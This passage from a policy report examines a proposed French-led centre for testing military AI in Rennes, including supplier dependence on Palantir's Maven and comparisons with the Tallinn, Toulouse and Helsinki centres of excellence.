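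A government's choice should depend on how soon it might have to fight and how easily it could leave the supplier later. Poland is on the eastern flank, so several years without a mature system could be very dangerous. France is farther from the likely front and has an industry that can build an alternative, so it has more reason to wait. Poland's decision is therefore defensible if the army can take its data out in a usable form when the contract ends and keeps some people trained on other systems. The ministry does not appear to have published the terms for leaving.

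### What can a centre that builds nothing change?

ICAID could make its members' dependence on Maven easier to measure and less costly to end, but it cannot give them an alternative or influence American policy.

A useful first task for staff in Rennes would be to define a common format for exchanging data and test it with France, Germany and Poland. France is developing Arcadia, Germany wants its own data platform, and Poland has bought Maven. These choices are unlikely to change soon, so the members need a way to send a detected target from one system to another without losing important details, such as the time of detection and the software's confidence level.

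They could also test how well a system works without its supplier. A member would disconnect Maven or another product from outside support for a month and record what stopped working. In a second trial, it would test the program on vehicles that were not in the training data and see whether the member's own engineers could correct the errors. These tests would identify specific weaknesses, so the allies would not have to argue about sovereignty in general terms. French products should be tested too, because a Polish army that could not repair Arcadia without French help would also be dependent.

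The centre's members would have more bargaining power if they jointly used the contract clauses it could draft. Besides the right to inspect updates, they could ask every supplier for the right to export their data and share test results with one another. Palantir might refuse these terms to one small country, but it would have more reason to accept them from five governments. Poland has already signed its contract, so it could add the clauses only by renegotiating or renewing it.

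All of this depends on Palantir taking part and on NCIA sharing what it has learned about Maven with a body outside NATO, which neither is obliged to do. The members' strongest means of persuasion is their spending. If they bought only products that had gone through the common tests, American and European companies would both have a reason to cooperate.

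## What have earlier centres achieved, with and without NATO accreditation?

Earlier centres have trained thousands of people and drafted NATO doctrine, but there is much less evidence of their effect on what governments and armed forces do. Accreditation gave the centres in Tallinn and Toulouse a formal role in NATO's training and doctrine. The centre in Helsinki has worked with NATO since 2017 without accreditation, which suggests that ICAID can open quickly and do useful work outside the alliance. But the Helsinki centre had NATO's political backing from the start, which ICAID has not received so far.

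### The cyber defence centre in Tallinn

Estonia proposed a cyber defence centre in 2004, soon after joining NATO and three years before the cyberattacks that made other allies take the subject seriously. It founded the centre, the CCDCOE, on 14 May 2008 with Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Spain, according to the centre's own history, *Our mission & vision*. The North Atlantic Council accredited the centre five months later, in October, and gave it international military status at the same time.

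The centre has since grown from seven members to 39. Ireland and Japan, which are outside NATO, joined in 2023 along with Ukraine and Iceland, as Telecoms Tech News reported.

In 2025 the centre taught nearly 600 people in residential and mobile courses and about 8,000 online, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. It is also the custodian of NATO's doctrine for cyberspace operations. Since January 2018 it has coordinated cyber defence training for all NATO bodies, a role granted by the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation. NATO would probably not give either role to an unaccredited centre.

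The CCDCOE's largest event is Locked Shields, an annual exercise that began in 2010. Teams defend military systems and critical infrastructure against simulated attacks in real time, while also dealing with legal questions, the media and strategic decisions. Four nations took part in the first edition, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). In April 2026, more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, according to the CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). NATO entered its own experts in a joint team with Norway and Iceland, according to NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026).

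This growth is evidence that governments value the exercise, since they would be unlikely to keep sending teams to one they found useless, but it does not show that their networks became safer. To find that out, the centre would have to compare how teams handled equally difficult attacks over several years, or check whether countries changed their procedures after an exercise.

### Did states use the Tallinn Manual?

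The centre's best-known product is the Tallinn Manual, a book on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The project began in 2009, and the first edition was published in 2013. It covered the most serious operations, which amount to a use of force or take place in an armed conflict. The second edition, published in 2017, added the more common incidents that fall below that level. Nineteen legal experts wrote the second edition, and legal advisers from nearly 50 states took part in the wider process. The manual gives the experts' own reading of the law and does not bind any state.

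Efrony and Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) examines whether states accepted that reading, using eleven cases of cyber operations from after the manual's first edition came out. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules, and said that states' interest in making the law more certain was uneven. They also thought that states might come to view the rules more favourably as the need to coordinate responses to cyberattacks grew.

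This is better evidence than sales or citations, because it concerns what states did. But governments often say little about cyber operations, so a ministry's lawyers could use the manual without anyone outside knowing. The study also appeared only a year after the second edition, so states had had little time to react to the newer rules.

A law-review essay, *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, is more positive about the manual's influence. It defines an "interpretation catalyst" as something that makes a government or other body decide how it reads a legal rule, and also shapes that decision. The essay credits the Tallinn process with driving states to consider and further develop the rules for cyberspace. This is compatible with Efrony and Shany's findings, since a government can be pushed into forming a view and then disagree with the manual. In 2025 the centre published a handbook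 to help states write national positions on the subject, which suggests it expected many to do so.

It is less clear whether courts have relied on the manual. A judge could cite it as expert opinion but would not have to follow it.

The manual is an encouraging example for ICAID because its influence did not come from accreditation. NATO's approval gave the centre a recognised name, which probably helped it attract experts, but did not make their opinions law or alliance policy. A good method for testing military AI could spread similarly if armies found it useful. ICAID might even have an easier task than the lawyers in Tallinn, because an army can adopt a test without its government taking a position on a disputed legal question.

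### The space centre in Toulouse

The Toulouse space centre is the closest precedent for Rennes. France also hosts it, and chose a city where the French military's Space Command and the space agency CNES already had specialists. NATO selected the French proposal in 2021, two years after adopting its first space policy, according to Machi's *NATO’s forthcoming space center for excellence hits key milestone* (2023).

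Fifteen nations signed the founding memorandum for the NATO Space Centre of Excellence (COE) in Paris on 18 January 2023. The North Atlantic Council accredited the centre almost six months later, on 14 July, as NATO Allied Command Transformation announced in *Lift-off, NATO Launches New Space Centre of Excellence* (2023). The centre declared full operational capability on 19 January 2026, three years after the memorandum, when it inaugurated its new building, according to NATO Space COE.

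The project reached both accreditation and full operation at least half a year late. *The new NATO Space Centre of Excellence*, a 2022 article by JAPCC, the allied air power centre in Germany, had given a timetable with accreditation in the second half of that year and full operation by mid-2025.

The centre started work before it was fully operational. In April 2024 it became custodian of NATO's planned space doctrine, which covers how to organise and plan for the use of space in military operations. It produced two drafts in 2025 and aimed to publish the doctrine in 2026. Its staff helped develop NATO's first space wargame, and they simulate an opponent's space activities in major exercises. Nearly 300 people from 29 countries attended the centre's first conference.

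Drafting NATO's space doctrine is a more important result than the conference, because allied staffs are supposed to use the doctrine when they plan operations. It is too early to know how much the doctrine will change what they do.

Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom are all members of the centre in Toulouse, so three of ICAID's four declared partners already have experience of working in a centre that France hosts. *NATO Space Centre of Excellence Reaches Full Operational Capability* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026) reports that the United States and Canada were also negotiating to become sponsors in January 2026. The same month, the press reported American plans to cut posts in the centres. The United States may therefore have been choosing between centres rather than rejecting all of them, and it evidently did not object to every French-led centre.

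### The hybrid threats centre in Helsinki

The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, or Hybrid CoE, deals with hostile acts that combine methods such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic pressure, usually without open war. Despite its name, it is not a NATO-accredited Centre of Excellence. Finland, its host, was not yet in the alliance when the centre opened, so it could not have offered NATO an accredited centre.

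The idea for Hybrid CoE came from the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief in April 2016. That December, the Council of the EU and the North Atlantic Council endorsed proposals that supported it, according to Hybrid CoE's *Establishment*. Nine states, including France, Germany, Poland and Sweden, signed the founding memorandum on 11 April 2017, and Italy joined the following year. All five of ICAID's declared participants have therefore already joined a security centre outside NATO's accreditation system.

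The governments first considered a binding treaty that would have made the centre an international organisation. They dropped the idea because several national parliaments would have had to approve the treaty, delaying the project, according to the Finnish parliamentary committee report *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 10/2017 vp* (2017). They instead signed a memorandum that is not legally binding.

The centre's legal basis is a Finnish law, the *Act on the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats* (Prime Minister's Office, Finland, 2019, available in English), which made the centre a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. The law also exempts the centre from direct taxes and protects its premises and archives. Staff have immunity from Finnish courts for what they say and do in their official work, though not for traffic offences.

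The law came into force on 1 July 2017, less than three months after the memorandum. The centre reached initial operational capability on 1 September, according to its announcement, *European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats starts operating in Helsinki* (Hybrid CoE, 2017). In July, the Finnish government had expected this to happen in early 2018, according to Research Professional News' *More countries join centre on hybrid threats* (2017).

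Hybrid CoE now has 35 member states. It puts its core budget at €5 million a year, about half of which Finland pays. The budget is more than three times the roughly €1.5 million a year that the Finnish committee expected in 2017. In January 2025 the centre had 44 staff, and 18 of its experts were on secondment from member states (Hybrid CoE, 2025).

As a rough estimate, ICAID in Rennes would need just under €4 million a year for its minimum of 34 staff at the same cost per person, excluding large computers. If France paid half and its four declared partners split the rest equally, each partner would pay almost €500,000, compared with about €70,000 for the average member in Helsinki. A larger membership would make ICAID much cheaper for each partner.

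Hybrid CoE's work consists mainly of research, training and exercises. With the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, it interviewed about two dozen Ukrainian officials and experts for a report on how Ukraine fights Russian disinformation. It also taught 23 professors from Ukrainian universities to design games for practising responses to hybrid threats, according to Defense.info's *The Evolution of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats* (2025). The European Security and Defence College reported that more than 35 officials from 16 EU countries attended a course Hybrid CoE ran with the European Defence Agency.

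The centre works with NATO despite having no NATO accreditation. It describes itself as the only body that enables the EU and NATO to work and hold exercises together on hybrid threats. Staff from both organisations attend its board meetings by invitation, and its experts present their work to NATO's political and military bodies. An annual retreat lets senior officials from the two organisations talk informally.

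The United States, a founding member of Hybrid CoE, left in February 2026 after a presidential memorandum of 7 January ordered withdrawal from a number of international organisations. The Trump administration argued that Hybrid CoE and another forum it was leaving were duplicative, inefficient and out of line with American priorities, according to ITIF's *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026). The centre's director, Teija Tiilikainen, called the decision regrettable and said work would continue with the EU, NATO and the other members, according to Hybrid CoE.

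### How do the three centres compare?

The table measures time from the founding memorandum. The dates mark different stages, so they do not show that Helsinki reached the same level as Toulouse in much less time.

| | Tallinn | Toulouse | Helsinki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from founding | 5 months to accreditation | 6 months to accreditation, 3 years to full operation | Under 5 months to initial operation |
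| Members | 39 | 15 (January 2026) | 35 |
| Staff | No figure in NATO's catalogue | About 50 planned | 44 (January 2025) |
| Status | NATO-accredited since 2008 | NATO-accredited since 2023 | Legal person under Finnish law, not accredited |
| Best-documented result | Tallinn Manual | Drafts of NATO's space doctrine | Research and exercises for EU and NATO countries |

A centre's age explains the differences better than its staff numbers do. Tallinn has had 18 years to build its reputation. Helsinki has more than twice as many members as Toulouse, with about as many staff. The subject also matters, because nearly every government has computer networks to defend, while far fewer run military satellites.

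### Output is easier to count than effect

Most of the public evidence about these centres consists of numbers of courses, participants and publications, which do not show whether the centres have made any army better at its job.

When the Toulouse centre reached full operation, NATO's Allied Command Transformation said that success would be measured by outputs that allies can adopt and reuse in their training, exercises, planning and doctrine. This is a better standard than the totals in the command's catalogue, which do not show how many of the centres' projects an ally went on to use.

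There appears to be little academic research on how the centres affect armed forces. Efrony and Shany's study is useful partly because it compared one centre's best-known product with what states did afterwards. A similar study of a doctrine centre might compare exercise orders and plans from before and after a new publication to see whether officers had changed how they worked.

The lack of such evidence also makes political disputes hard to settle. The American government called the Helsinki centre's work duplicative, while the centre says that no other body does the same work. A list of workshops cannot show who is right, but it would help to know which decisions members made differently because of the centre and whether another organisation could have given them the same help.

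ICAID has an advantage here because some of its effects should be measurable. Its members could count how often one army accepted another's test results instead of repeating the test, and estimate how much time and money this saved. They could also record how many faults the common tests found before soldiers used a system. For a fair comparison, they would need to record, before the centre opens in 2027, how long their current tests take.

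### What does ICAID gain by starting without accreditation?

The main advantage of proceeding without accreditation is speed. Accreditation is not always slow, since the Council approved both accredited centres within about six months of their founding memorandums. But NATO has paused new centres and has not announced when the pause will end.

The announced summer opening is possible. If ICAID's members signed an agreement in March 2027 and moved as fast as Helsinki's founders, the centre could start work in August. The French ministry also wants it to be fully operational during 2027, at most nine months after the March meeting, whereas Toulouse needed three years from its memorandum. ICAID will be somewhat smaller and can use AMIAD's people and equipment, but the target still looks very ambitious. The ministry may mean less by "fully operational" than a complete staff and a full programme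 of work.

Starting outside NATO also lets the founders choose members freely. Hybrid CoE has members outside NATO, such as Austria and Ireland, with their own seats on its board. ICAID could likewise admit Ukraine, which has more recent experience of using AI in a major war than any ally. Ukraine takes part in the Tallinn centre without a vote and is only a partner of Hybrid CoE in Helsinki. Full membership would appeal to Kyiv, though no public report suggests that the founders have discussed it.

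### What does it lose?

ICAID's largest loss is probably its standing in NATO's planning. The Tallinn centre is in charge of a common publication and coordinates training for the whole alliance, and ICAID will have no such official role.

Hybrid CoE works around this through regular contact with NATO officials. But its role dates back to proposals that the North Atlantic Council endorsed in 2016, before the centre existed. ICAID was created during a NATO pause and has no equivalent endorsement. It could start by inviting NATO staff to its board meetings, as Hybrid CoE does. Allies on its board could also submit its methods to NATO committees as national proposals.

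The effect of accreditation on access to classified networks is less certain. In its catalogue, NATO Allied Command Transformation says only that classified requests for a centre's help go through separate channels. Accreditation may therefore not give a centre access automatically. Access presumably also depends on cleared staff, secure premises and the consent of whoever owns the information.

ICAID's members can share national secrets with each other if they have suitable agreements. NATO information is harder to share, because a centre outside the alliance would probably need special permission to store it. Testing NATO's Maven system would be hardest, since it runs on the alliance's classified network. Less sensitive cooperation should be easier. Approved users from allied defence ministries can access the command's unclassified portal, where centres post work programmes, so officers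 seconded to Rennes could probably get accounts.

Legal status is a smaller problem, though France and its partners cannot ignore it. According to the allied air power centre's 2022 article, a centre gains international status with its founding memorandum, but according to the command's more recent catalogue, it gains that status after accreditation. ICAID should therefore not count on having international status when it opens.

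Allied officers posted to Rennes would probably still come under the general agreement on allied forces, as those in Riga did at first. The position of civilian experts is less clear, especially if they come from outside NATO. The centre also needs its own legal form before it can hire people or sign a contract for computers. AMIAD could do both on its behalf at first, but that would make the centre look even more French.

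A French law like Finland's would solve most of these problems. Its most useful provision might be the protection of archives, because a German or Polish ministry would be more willing to hand over reports of failed tests if French authorities had no right to inspect them. Finland passed its law within three months of the founding memorandum, but France's presidential election in spring 2027 may leave its parliament little time to pass one before the centre is due to open.
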